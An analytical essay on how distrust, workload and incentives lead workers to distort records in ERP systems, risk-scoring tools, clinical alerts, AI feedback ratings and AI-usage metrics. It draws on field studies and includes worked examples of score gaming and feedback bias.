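Workers in the Manchester workshop shared logins simply because logging in and out took too long. About ten of them used SAP, four or five at a time, on a single terminal. The first to arrive logged in, and the others used that login for the rest of the shift. One planner said that they could more or less rely on each other not to abuse it. Trust between colleagues therefore helped to make these records false, as it did for the nurses who signed as witnesses without going to the bedside. A model that used the logs to estimate how fast each person worked would credit one employee with the whole group's work and treat the others as idle. Managers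 cared mostly about the team's total output, which the shared login did not affect.

Late entries distorted the record of how long jobs took. Staff opened a service order in SAP for each job on a train and were supposed to close it when they finished. One person might open and close up to about 60 orders on a night shift, and people often forgot to close some. SAP then showed mechanics as busy when they were free. A model trained on these orders would predict that some short jobs take days. Sometimes work began before anyone had opened an order. If nobody noticed, Alstom was not paid for the repair and had no record of it.

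Alstom's staff kept spreadsheets mostly because SAP's reports were poor. One of the company's SAP facilitators, who worked to improve how people used the software, worried that two colleagues could bring different figures from the same source to the same meeting. Alstom and Virgin Trains also emailed each other spreadsheets to settle disagreements about work and prices, and made their changes there instead of in SAP. A model trained on SAP's records could therefore learn from figures that both companies had already abandoned.

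Ignatiadis and Nandhakumar (2006), in *Organizational work with enterprise systems*, report similar problems from 29 interviews at a transport company they call RTC. Staff left out customers' details, so the company did work without knowing whom to bill. The paper and the thesis quote an SAP facilitator in the same words, so they probably share their fieldwork and should not count as independent evidence. In *The Effect of ERP System Workarounds on Organizational Control*, Ignatiadis and Nandhakumar (2009) conclude more broadly that companies often install ERP software to gain control over their data and operations, and that users can reduce that control by working around the software.

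How much staff avoid the software can change over time. In *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, Boudreau and Robey (2005) studied a large government agency after it introduced an ERP system. Users at first avoided the system as much as possible and later worked around its constraints in unintended ways. They attribute the change to improvised learning, which project leaders, expert users and colleagues encouraged, rather than to any change in trust. Data from such an agency would probably be sparse at first, then fuller but entered in ways the system's designers did not intend. A model trained on both periods could treat the change in recording as a change in the agency's work.

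### What mechanics write about a failure

The labels used to train models that predict equipment failures often come from maintenance records. These should show what broke, why, and what the mechanic did, but Alstom's records had gaps in all three.

Alstom used different codes for normal maintenance and for "abnormal work", meaning repairs for damage outside its contract, such as a toilet vandalised by a passenger. Abnormal work made up 10–15% of the total, and Alstom could charge customers extra for it. But mechanics often did not know the contracts well enough to tell the two apart, so some wrong codes were honest errors rather than miscoding.

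The company appointed a manager to look through the orders for abnormal work coded as normal, so that it could correct the code and claim the money. It had no comparable financial reason to look for normal work coded as abnormal. If it didn't look for those mistakes, the errors left after the manager's corrections would tend to overstate the share of failures due to vandalism and accidents and understate the share due to wear, which is the most important information for a maintenance model.

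Mechanics also entered what amounted to placeholders in SAP. Each step of a detailed check had a field for what they found, but they very commonly ticked the step as "tested" and left the field empty. The tick did not distinguish a part that was fine from one with a fault the mechanic had fixed on the spot. Ignatiadis found that most users left the field empty because they saw no point in the extra detail. The head of Alstom's reliability group, which investigated why trains failed, said that "a lot of the information that gets put in is completely rubbish" and blamed a belief that nobody ever used it again, which is nearly the opposite of a fear of surveillance.

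Free text caused a different problem because mechanics named the same part in different ways. Some wrote "High-axle box" and others used an abbreviation, and one production planner said that no one could program a computer to recognise that these were the same part. Current language models could match most such variants, so this matters much less than it did in 2007, but they cannot recover a finding that nobody wrote down.

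Customers such as Virgin Trains and ScotRail required Alstom to record faults in a separate rail industry system, Ravers, which allowed one line for the defect and one for the repair. Staff had to enter each job in both systems and often forgot one. To find out why a train had failed, the reliability group might need to search SAP, Ravers and two more systems. The group preferred to take the time of a failure from a system that logged train movements automatically, because it considered the times people typed into SAP inaccurate.

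### Clock numbers and "Big Brother"

The best evidence of distrust at Alstom concerns working hours. Each mechanic had to enter a personal clock number to record the time spent on a job. A facilitator said that mechanics might find this "a bit too Big Brother", although the company only wanted the total hours for the job. Two other employees expressed this worry themselves. One disliked the idea that anyone could monitor a colleague if they chose to. The other said that SAP put a name against everything, and that anyone who tried to bypass it would get into trouble.

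Ignatiadis attributes these fears to poor training and an incomplete understanding of how Alstom used the software. This seems a little unfair to the staff, since the thesis reports that facilitators ran reports on who had left required fields empty and looked at how long individual users took to complete their work. The staff were right about what others could see, though they may have been wrong about the consequences. The monitored users said that nobody acted on the reports or told them the results, and that they would have welcomed feedback.

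It is hard to know how many of the missing hours were due to fear. The procedure was long-winded, and mechanics had to divide their time between normal and abnormal work, which many could not do. Many typed their hours into a free-text field instead, so they were evidently not hiding how long the job took, although some may have wanted to leave out their clock numbers. Two employees whom Alstom asked to simplify the process proposed that mechanics record all their hours and let the sales department decide which were abnormal. If the missing hours appeared after that change, while clock numbers were still compulsory, fear was probably a minor cause.

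Distrust could make some entries more accurate. An employee who expects managers to trace every change has a good reason not to falsify a stock figure, but also a reason to leave an optional field blank. The record would then have fewer false values but more gaps.

The research on ERP workarounds is not well suited to settling this. White (2023), in *Workarounds in enterprise systems*, lists eleven studies. Of the ten with a stated number of interviews, only one had more than 49. Several had to deal with interviewees' concern that their managers would learn what they had said. White also found little discussion of downstream effects and no interviews with the people who receive the altered data.

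### False values from people with nothing to fear

A form that does not fit the facts can produce false entries even without distrust. In *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025) asked 15 volunteers, most with a computing background, to type prepared records into three simple programs for exam grades, new employees and conference registrations. In each program, 15 of the 26 records did not fit the form. For example, one exam grade was 105 on a scale that stopped at 100, and some employees had several phone numbers for a single box. The volunteers did not know that the experiment was about workarounds.

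Volunteers skipped the awkward information in only 22 of 675 cases. In the rest, they entered at least part of it, using 898 workarounds in all because some records needed more than one. Many volunteers changed a value to one the form would accept and explained the change in a comment box. Some entries were false. Volunteers ticked "fan" for an employee whose record listed air conditioning, or chose vegetarian pasta for a guest who wanted pasta with meat. To indicate a dietary preference, some ticked "allergic" for a guest with no recorded allergy.

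Zaheri and colleagues scored each workaround from 1 to 4 for how well it preserved the original meaning, and high scores were more common than low ones. But a high score does not always mean that an AI system will interpret the data correctly, because a score of 3 includes cases where the information survived somewhere else in the program, such as a comment. A person who reads the whole record will understand it, but a model that uses only the tick box will wrongly classify the guest as having an allergy.

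In about 88% of sessions with a program, the volunteers used the same type of workaround every time they met the same type of problem. This consistency makes false values harder to notice, because they look like a genuine category, but easier to correct once an analyst learns the convention.

These volunteers entered invented data while a program logged their keystrokes, and they may have tried harder than a tired employee would. The experiment therefore cannot establish how often false entries occur in companies, but it shows that an analyst who finds many odd values in a field should check the form before blaming distrust.

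### Workarounds that improve the data

Some workarounds are helpful. Li, Haake and Mueller (2017), in *Explaining the Influence of Workarounds on Effective Use*, studied a chemical company they call CeCo, which used a large planning system to forecast demand on three continents. One of the researchers worked at the company for nine months, and the team held 11 interviews with eight employees. They describe seven workarounds built with Excel spreadsheets, Access databases or the statistical programming language R. Managers had approved or at least tolerated these workarounds, partly because adapting the planning system would have taken at least a year.

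CeCo's staff had good reason to distrust the system's forecasts, which one sales representative called "really a disaster". Another said that most of the company's business came between January and June and that demand was always very low in July and August, but the forecasts missed this pattern. So the central IT team built a better model in R. Planners downloaded the sales history, used the model to forecast the next 6 to 12 months, and uploaded the results to the planning system.

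Like the planner with the pump seals, these planners expected the software to be wrong. She changed an input to get the answer she wanted, but they replaced the calculation and left the sales history alone, so a model later trained on that history will reflect what customers bought.

Two of the Access databases helped staff to correct records. In one, staff could fix customer details through menus that stopped them from changing the details of other people's customers. The other compared locations in the planning system with those in the ERP system and showed which ones needed updating. Before this database existed, the people responsible had tended to leave mismatches alone until a planner complained. Three of the Excel workarounds only made existing data easier to read.

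Li and colleagues use these cases to dispute an earlier theory that workarounds generally reflect a poor understanding of the software. CeCo's workarounds clearly took knowledge and skill. But they deliberately studied workarounds that managers accepted, so they cannot show how common useful ones are. The evidence that the R model helped comes from the people who used it, and they give no figures for forecast accuracy before and after.

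*Analysis of enterprise resource planning (ERP) system workarounds with a resilience perspective* (Yılmaz Börekçi, Büyüksaatçı Kiriş and Batmaca, 2020) reviewed the research and concluded that workarounds can prevent failures in the short term, but may stop a company from correcting the system's faults if they become routine. CeCo's R model carries this risk, because planners who have good forecasts to upload have less reason to press for better ones from the planning system. Unless the uploaded forecasts are labelled with their source, anyone who later evaluates the planning system could also mistakenly credit it with forecasts that the R model produced.

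## Entries adjusted to steer an algorithm's score

The planner who understated her stock of pump seals chose a number that would make the software order more. Workers can adjust any entry this way once they know it feeds a score. A nurse who thinks nobody reads a field may fill it in carelessly, and her errors will go in all directions. If she knows the field determines how many colleagues she gets tonight, she has a reason to skew her entries in one direction, especially where a small change would affect staffing.

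### Three points short of another nurse

Suppose a hospital's software sets staffing by adding up points for patients' recorded needs, such as help with eating or hourly checks, and sends an extra nurse to any ward that reaches 65. The extra nurse is worth 5 units of effort to the nurse in charge, and each false point takes 1 unit, counting the typing, the risk of discovery and a bad conscience. If her ward truly scores 62, she adds three points, because 3 units of effort gain her 5. At 61, adding four points is still just worthwhile. At 60, the effort equals the gain, and we can assume she leaves the score alone. The hospital's data will then contain no scores from 61 to 64 and a great many of exactly 65.

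Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. "Contestant" sees the rule and decides whether to change a case before submitting it. Contestant gets 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, minus the cost of any change, so a change is worth making only if it costs less than 2. (The ward example uses 5 instead of 2.) Jury wants to classify cases correctly by their original values, so it should pick the rule that is most accurate after Contestant responds.

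The hospital could respond by raising the threshold to 70. Wards that truly score 61 to 64 would then need at least six false points, too many for the extra nurse to be worth it. Wards at 66 to 69 could still reach 70 with four or fewer. But an honest nurse whose ward scores 67 would get no help, although her ward met the original standard. The table assumes ten shifts at each true score from 61 to 69, and that a ward needs the extra nurse if its true score is 65 or more.

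| Nurses who adjust their entries | Wrong decisions with a threshold of 65 | Wrong decisions with a threshold of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 shifts get a nurse they do not need | 10 shifts go without a nurse they need |
| Half, at every score | 20 shifts get a nurse they do not need | 30 shifts go without a nurse they need |
| None | 0 | 50 shifts go without a nurse they need |

On these numbers, the higher threshold produces fewer wrong decisions only if more than five nurses in eight adjust their entries. It also gives honest nurses a good reason to start adding points. A threshold of 69 would produce no wrong decisions if every nurse adjusted their entries, but any honest nurses would still lose out at scores of 65 to 68.

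Finding the best rule is harder outside a toy example. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs with a simple structure, such as when each state has a fixed value and the cost of moving up is the difference between two values. They prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method and most theorists doubt there is one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is similarly hard to find a rule that merely beats the rules closest to it. In an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of its cost was only roughly right. They could base that estimate on the revenue a spammer loses by toning down a message, but a hospital would have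 to guess the burden on a nurse of entering a false point.

It could also raise that cost. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as an omission in work on strategic classification. If the hospital's checks catch one false total in five, and the penalty for discovery is 10 units, a nurse who adjusts a total faces an expected penalty of 2. She will then add two points at most, so only nurses on wards at 63 and 64 will cheat, and wards that honestly score 65 will still get their nurse.

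The nurse in this example could add three points without distrusting anyone, and she has to trust the software to respond as designed. She acts out of distrust if she adds them because she expects the score to understate her patients' needs, or expects managers to leave her short-handed whatever she records.

### What call screeners in Allegheny County can change

The best field evidence comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a predictive model that the hotline has used since August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener gathers information and runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the county investigates by default,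 and a supervisor who disagrees has to go through an override procedure.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The screeners took 32 calls during the observations, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool.

Screeners have little control over most inputs, because the tool pulls hundreds of them from administrative records. The main exception is the type of allegation, which screeners choose from a fixed list. The county added this input in 2018 because workers wanted the score to reflect what the caller had alleged. One participant described not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when it seemed that they would raise the score unfairly. This participant was clearly choosing entries with the score in mind, but that is one person's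 remark, and the study did not measure how common the practice was.

Workers also calculated the score with a relative left out, then with the relative included, and compared the two. Kawakami and colleagues present this as a way to learn how the tool behaves, and do not report that anyone kept the version they preferred. They also note that workers could not change the inputs much without making the case record less thorough or less accurate.

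The county published documentation about the model on the web but told its own screeners very little, so that they would not manipulate the inputs. Hardt and colleagues had warned that secrecy is not a robust defence against gaming, because information leaks and people can work out a rule from its decisions. The screeners did this by betting on what the next score would be and discussing surprising ones across the office, and they got fairly good at predicting scores.

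Many screeners believed that adding people to a report raised the score. That was true for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it. A screener who left a child off a report to lower the score might well have raised it. Workers had formed theories about the score despite the secrecy, and the secrecy had made those theories less accurate.

Withholding details of how the score was calculated was meant to prevent gaming, but it also fed workers' distrust, which was one of their motives for gaming the score. One supervisor ran the same case several times and saw the score move from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable, and one compared using it to "religious faith". Several said they would make better use of the score if they understood it.

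Screeners who disagreed with the tool could override it without changing any entries. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff accepted 61% of the automatic recommendations to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018, so they rejected about four in ten. However, workers told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team monitored how often they overrode the tool, and some agreed with high scores against their own judgement. Choosing a milder allegation could avoid a recorded override by keeping a case's score below 18.

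### Police officers who cannot ignore the software, and judges who can

Whether staff have to use a score seems to affect how they resist it. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on long-term observation of a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, staff resented predictive software because they feared it would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. The second fear is distrust of the employer's intentions. Staff responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. The police were under more direct pressure to use the software, whereas legal professionals could ignore it without consequences.

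The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021) describes a ride-along from Brayne's fieldwork in Los Angeles. Brayne saw an officer type in his address by hand, though the car's automatic tracker could have recorded it. He explained that the police union opposed the tracking of officers. The address may have been accurate, but an analyst who used typed addresses to work out how long patrols spend in each area would have only the places and times that officers chose to enter.

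Officers in the same department could also raise a score without recording anything false. Operation LASER, a programme that ended in 2019, gave a person one point for each new contact with the police. A sergeant told Brayne that someone stopped for jaywalking one day and for not signalling a turn the next would have two points. More points justified more surveillance, which made further stops more likely. Even if every card was true, the total would still depend heavily on whom officers had decided to stop. Distrust of the system had little to do with it. One captain wanted to get as many people as possible "in the system", in the hope that the data would help to solve some later crime.

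The evidence from courts is mostly about risk scores that go unused. In *Algorithms in practice*, Christin found gaming, foot-dragging and open criticism in both newsrooms and criminal courts. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) says that many of the judges and prosecutors did not use the scores, and many court staff questioned the reliability of tools made by private companies. One former prosecutor called the inputs "controversial".

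*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) disputes that distrust explains such cases. It examines a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that had no effect on sentences, according to the state sentencing commission's initial analysis. Even firm supporters of risk assessment disliked this tool. The study attributes the tool's neglect to differing county customs on pre-sentence reports, changes the commission made after years of resistance, and poor communication with judges. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) uses evidence from four large American criminal courts to consider another motive, judges' concern for the legitimacy of their institution.

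A judge who ignores a score is much less of a problem for anyone who later trains a model than an officer who obscures the data, because the judge's decision, good or bad, leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Probation officers and sales staff who complied on paper

Probation officers often fill in the risk assessment themselves, so they have more control over it than Allegheny's screeners have over theirs. Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, analysed a national survey of American community supervision staff. They focused on staff who had to complete such a tool and base decisions on it, and statistically grouped them by their patterns of answers. About half completed the tool carefully and honestly and tended to follow it. The others completed it but often made decisions that did not match the result, and some manipulated the information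 they entered.

The survey relied on officers' own accounts, so it probably understates manipulation. Miller and Maloney list factors that might explain the difference, including officers' belief in the tools and whether they thought the agency's procedures were fair. These correspond roughly to trust in a tool's accuracy and trust in an employer. Training, monitoring and the agency's own confidence in its tool may also have mattered. A survey of this kind cannot easily establish whether distrust came before manipulation or after it, and an officer who has watched colleagues invent answers has good reason not to believe the result.

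Exhaustion can produce bad assessments too. Colorado Probation's *Probation and Parole Officers’ Compliance With Case Management Tools* summarises a survey in which some officers broke the rules by, among other things, completing the tool carelessly. It links non-compliance to emotional exhaustion and a detached attitude towards offenders. An exhausted officer who ticks boxes at random adds noise, whereas an officer who wants a client to avoid stricter supervision lowers the score, most often when the client is just above the threshold.

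*Make Way for the Algorithms* describes how account managers at a large telecoms company pretended to go along with an algorithmic system they did not want. The field study lasted two years, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The account managers were used to winning business through personal relationships, but said they were using the new technology to find sales opportunities. The data scientists who had introduced it hid how little the account managers used it and declared it a great success. Management believed them and adopted the system fully, which eventually made the account managers redundant.

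These account managers objected to the change itself, and the published summaries do not report that they altered any input to the model. They falsified the evidence about whether the model worked. Sales they made with the old method presumably looked like successes for the new one. Refusing openly might not have saved their jobs, but it would have given management a more accurate idea of what the algorithm could do.

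### Cheating the score or correcting it

Workers who adjust entries sometimes spoil a good score. If the staffing software measures need well, a nurse who changes a 62 to a 65 takes a colleague away from a ward that needs her more.

But suppose her ward has a confused patient who keeps trying to climb out of bed, and the form has no box for this. She adds three points by recording that another patient needs help with eating, and the ward gets a nurse it needs. Hardt and colleagues' model cannot represent this, because it defines the right decision as a function of the case's original values. By that definition, a ward with an original score of 62 should not get a nurse, so every adjustment across the threshold counts as gaming. The model is therefore misleading unless the form records everything that matters.

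Allegheny's screeners often knew things that the tool did not take into account. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the inputs included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another it was low, but the caller's allegations concerned a visiting relative whom the tool had no information about. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other again and again, and past reports raise the score. (The parents may have been steering it too, whether or not they knew that it existed.)

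There is some evidence that the screeners' judgement was good. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) describes a technical fault that caused the tool to show them miscalculated scores in certain cases, and examines whether experienced workers compensated for it better. Kawakami and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of the same fault found that workers were collectively able to compensate for the wrong scores. This supports letting staff disagree with a score more than it supports letting them alter its inputs, since they were often mistaken about how the inputs were weighted. During the observations, one screener said that allegations had no effect, then added two to an old case and saw the score rise.

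The purpose of the score can also determine whether an adjustment is a correction. The Allegheny tool predicts bad outcomes over two years, while screeners mostly want to know whether the child is safe now. A county official attributed the disagreement to a lack of trust in the tool, but some workers rejected the idea of basing these decisions on long-term risk. A screener who tones down an allegation because the child is in no immediate danger may make the score a better guide to current safety but a worse predictor of outcomes over two years.

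Even a justified adjustment makes the record inaccurate. The staffing score is now right for the ward, but a patient who can eat unaided is recorded as unable to. Any other program that uses the record will treat that entry as true. In Allegheny, the tool uses the types of past allegations as well as current ones, so an allegation that a screener leaves out today could also lower the family's score the next time someone calls about them.

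An analyst cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of adjustment took place. If every nurse in the example adjusts, 50 shifts will score 65 and none will score from 61 to 64. The analyst would be right to suspect that nurses are aiming for the threshold. But the pattern would be the same whether all 40 of the raised shifts needed the extra nurse or none did, and the same again if nurses on wards just short of 65 had rechecked their patients and found real needs that they do not usually record.

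Checking what happened next is of limited help. If none of the 40 shifts had a fall, the wards may never have needed another nurse, or the extra nurse may have prevented the falls. Comparing them with shifts where an honest nurse left the score at 62 would not settle the question, because nurses may add points mainly on the worst nights. The problem is larger in child welfare. If a low score contributes to a decision not to investigate, the county may never find out whether the child was in danger.

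The hospital could get a better answer by having a nurse from another ward assess a sample of the same patients without seeing their original scores, and note any needs that the form leaves out. The fault in Allegheny provided a similar check by accident, because analysts knew that some of the scores were wrong and could see how screeners had responded. They could see this only because the screeners had disagreed with the scores openly. When a supervisor overrides a 19, the county still has the 19 on file, but if a screener leaves out an allegation and the tool returns 15, the county has no record that the score would have been 19.

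## Ratings, overrides and usage figures that mislead

When a supervisor openly overrides a risk score, the people who run the software know that someone disagreed with it, but they usually depend on a menu choice, a rating or a count to find out why. Developers can train an AI assistant towards the answers that users rated highly. Hospitals use override reasons to decide which alerts to repair or remove. Companies often take accepted suggestions as a sign that a tool is good, and heavy use as a reason to buy more of it. These methods work only if unhappy users complain, doctors pick the true reason, and people use a tool because it helps them.

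### When unhappy users go quiet

Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant 1,000 times in a month and are satisfied with 700 of the answers. They can click a thumbs up or a thumbs down after each answer. People click more often when they are irritated, so they rate 10% of the answers that satisfy them and 30% of those that don't. The company gets 70 approvals and 90 complaints, which is an approval rate of 44%, although staff were satisfied with 70% of the answers.

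Now suppose the dissatisfied users decide that complaining is pointless, and only 2% of them still respond. Complaints fall from 90 to 6 and approval rises to 92%, although the assistant has not improved.

| Situation | Approvals | Complaints | Approval rate | Uses that get a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 satisfied, both groups respond at 10% | 70 | 30 | 70% | 10% |
| 700 satisfied, 30% of the dissatisfied respond | 70 | 90 | 44% | 16% |
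| 700 satisfied, 2% of the dissatisfied respond | 70 | 6 | 92% | 7.6% |
| 500 satisfied, 2% of the dissatisfied respond | 50 | 10 | 83% | 6% |

In the last row the assistant has become much worse, yet its approval rate is almost twice what it was when people still complained. If *s* is the share of uses that satisfy the user, and dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the approval rate is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). It equals the true share only when *k* is 1. Here *k* drops from 3 to 0.2, and the company can't observe either *k* or *s*.

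The company can get a hint from the number of approvals about whether the assistant improved or dissatisfied users just complained less. If the assistant had improved until 980 of 1,000 uses were satisfactory, and people had kept their old rating habits, the company would have received 98 approvals and 6 complaints. If dissatisfied users had just complained less, complaints would also have fallen to 6, but approvals would have stayed at 70. This check fails if satisfied users change their rating habits too, so asking a random sample of users about a particular answer would be safer, provided they feel free to reply honestly.

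The users who did not leave ratings may distrust the company, either because they expect nobody to read the ratings or because they fear a reputation for resisting AI. They may also just be busy. Either way, the developer loses 84 examples of answers that went wrong, and a model tuned on the remaining ratings will learn mostly from the people it already suited.

### What doctors click to get past an alert

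Hospital software often prompts staff for a reason when they override a drug warning. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where staff could choose from a menu of eleven reasons. They chose none for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the doctor approved. So about four in five overrides had no usable explanation. Staff typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of what they typed was nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

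An analyst can discard "CCCC", but plausible reasons are harder to deal with. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care. The prescribers' most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (218 overrides), "will adjust dose as recommended" (84) and "patient has already tolerated combination" (78). Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination put the patient at risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

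Only 116 overrides had any other reason, so even if all of those were inappropriate, at least 42 inappropriate overrides must have had one of the three reassuring reasons. An analyst who took "will monitor as recommended" to mean that the doctor was managing the risk could switch off warnings that patients needed. This doesn't prove that the reasons were false, because a doctor may have monitored the patient as promised and still have chosen a bad combination. To measure false reasons, someone has to check the chart for evidence of the monitoring.

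Some of the reasons doctors select for overriding an alert are plans, so they cannot be true or false at the time. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and users overrode it 742 times. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, followed by reviewing the chart and discussing the matter with the patient. A doctor can sincerely intend to take a second reading and then run out of time, which makes the entry wrong even though nobody miscoded it. Users gave more informative reasons in their typed comments, where some disagreed with the recommendation, some said the patient could not tolerate the drug, and some thought the decision belonged to another doctor.

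Doctors are also right to override many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so the figure does not apply to alerts in general. But a doctor who sees twelve or thirteen irrelevant alerts for each relevant one will sensibly stop reading the menu of override reasons, much like the London nurses who increasingly chose the first reason on the list.

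This is distrust of the tool's accuracy, and it is well founded. Workload adds to the problem because an honest explanation takes longer than a click. Distrust of the employer may also contribute, though none of these studies tested that. A doctor who worries that a lawyer or manager will someday read the chart has a reason to enter "will monitor as recommended" rather than "this alert is useless".

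### Angry comments as fault reports

Some users type what they think of an alert. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, used these remarks to look for broken alerts at Partners HealthCare, now Mass General Brigham. A rule decides when an alert should appear. If the rule's logic is faulty, the alert may appear for the wrong patient or to the wrong member of staff, and the person who sees it is often the first to notice.

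*Cranky comments* reports that override comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of all the rules active in the system. This is a minimum, because the comments could not reveal faults that nobody complained about. The researchers also tried to find the faults without reading every comment. One method used a list of words that cranky people type, and another used a simple text classifier. Of the 20 candidates the classifier ranked highest, 17 were correct. Its overall score was 0.738, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers recommend that hospitals regularly monitor all override comments, and think the word list would be practical for a hospital with little money.

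*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes alerts that appeared when they shouldn't have. One alert reminds hospital doctors to check which medicines a newly admitted patient takes at home, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician merely opened the patient's record. Another appeared when doctors started this check before the pharmacists had finished their part. A high override rate for these alerts reflects problems with their design and doesn't measure how careful the doctors are.

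A doctor who types an angry complaint into an override box presumably still hopes someone will read it, while a person who types "CCCC" probably doesn't. If a hospital reprimands staff for rude comments, or collects comments for years without fixing anything, it can expect angry users to stop complaining. The number of overrides might not change, but the hospital would lose the comments it could use to identify broken alerts.

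### How a pass rate went from 44% to 89%

Managers can also distort feedback that users gave honestly. In 2018 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, ordered a new electronic health record system from Cerner. The first hospital to get it was in Spokane, Washington. VA OIG's *Training Deficiencies with VA’s New Electronic Health Record System* (2021), a review by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes about six weeks of training, starting with a short computer course and continuing with classes. Staff had to score at least 80% on a test for each module before they could use the system. The training group planned to use the scores to decide who needed more help and whether to change the training.

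VA OIG's *Senior Staff Gave Inaccurate Information to OIG Reviewers* (2022) explains what happened to those scores. In December 2020 inspectors asked for all the data from the group's evaluation of the training. In January they received a single slide reporting that staff had passed 89% of the tests within three attempts. Two months later, while reading the department's emails, the inspectors found an earlier draft of the slide with a figure of 44%.

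The group's leaders said they had removed some outliers, 30 people who had each taken the same test more than ten times. One person had taken a test 29 times. But these people made up only about 2% of the trainees, and simple arithmetic shows that they could not account for the change. If staff pass 44 tests in every 100, someone has to delete about 51 of the other 56 to get a pass rate of 89%. The inspectors' statistician could get close to 89% only by leaving out every failure, and a contractor who had supervised the analysis gave testimony that supported this. The slide had in effect reported how well people did if they passed. (It presumably fell short of 100% because some of them had needed more than three attempts.)

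The inspectors found carelessness but no intention to mislead. The leaders had asked the contractors to remove the outliers and seem not to have known that all the failures had been removed too. But they decided not to mention the outliers. The director for training strategy had asked whether to disclose the omission or "let it ride and defend it if they ask".

The leaders distrusted the 44% figure because it did not fit what they had seen of the trainees. They had it recalculated, then accepted 89% without checking how the contractors had got it. Nothing suggests that the trainees distrusted anyone or cheated. But anyone who later investigated strange entries in Spokane's records might have looked at the 89%, ruled out poor training, and blamed the staff for resisting the new system.

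### Needless work for the token counter

Employees can manipulate usage figures by changing what they do, even though these figures seem harder to falsify than a rating or a menu choice because software records them automatically. In 2026 many employees did this by "tokenmaxxing", which means using up as many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) as possible.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and internal leaderboards tracked how many tokens employees consumed. Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that some employees used MeshClaw, a tool for building AI agents, to automate unnecessary tasks. Amazon had told employees that the token statistics would not affect performance evaluations, but several did not believe it, including one who said "Managers are looking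 at it."

That disbelief is a clear example of distrust, but not everyone who inflated their count had the same motive. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management told them they were not using AI enough, which required no suspicion about what managers might secretly be doing. Another, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, said maximising the score was "the most fun I've had at work". A usage log would show all of these people as enthusiastic users.

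Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. The official announcement said the board had met its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. A spokesperson described the leaderboard as an unofficial project built by employees and said Amazon did not track individual usage as a performance metric.

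A memo Amazon published in October makes the staff's earlier doubts look fairly reasonable. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo calls measures such as token use "deeply flawed" but also says engineers may appropriately consider them when thinking about their careers. The memo does not say whether formal reviews or promotion decisions use them. An engineer who believed in May that tokens did not matter would now have reason to doubt that.

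The memo defends the measures by saying that they have correlated well with the results Amazon cares about, and that the teams that use AI the most deliver more. That may be true, but teams with more to build would also use more tokens, whatever AI added to their output, and the correlation will weaken as more people run agents just to raise their token counts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, describes a check that could help, in which managers look at the heaviest tenth of users to see whether their output has risen too, and at the lightest tenth to understand why they use AI so little. The check works less well if managers judge output by counting code changes, because an agent run to use up tokens can also produce a lot of code.

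The memo also tells engineers that if AI does not help with their work, this is "a finding, not a failing", and asks them to document the reasons. This gives light users a way to report a problem instead of hiding it. Whether they do so will probably depend on what happens to the first few who report one. Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which Tilo says tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure should be harder to inflate than a token count.

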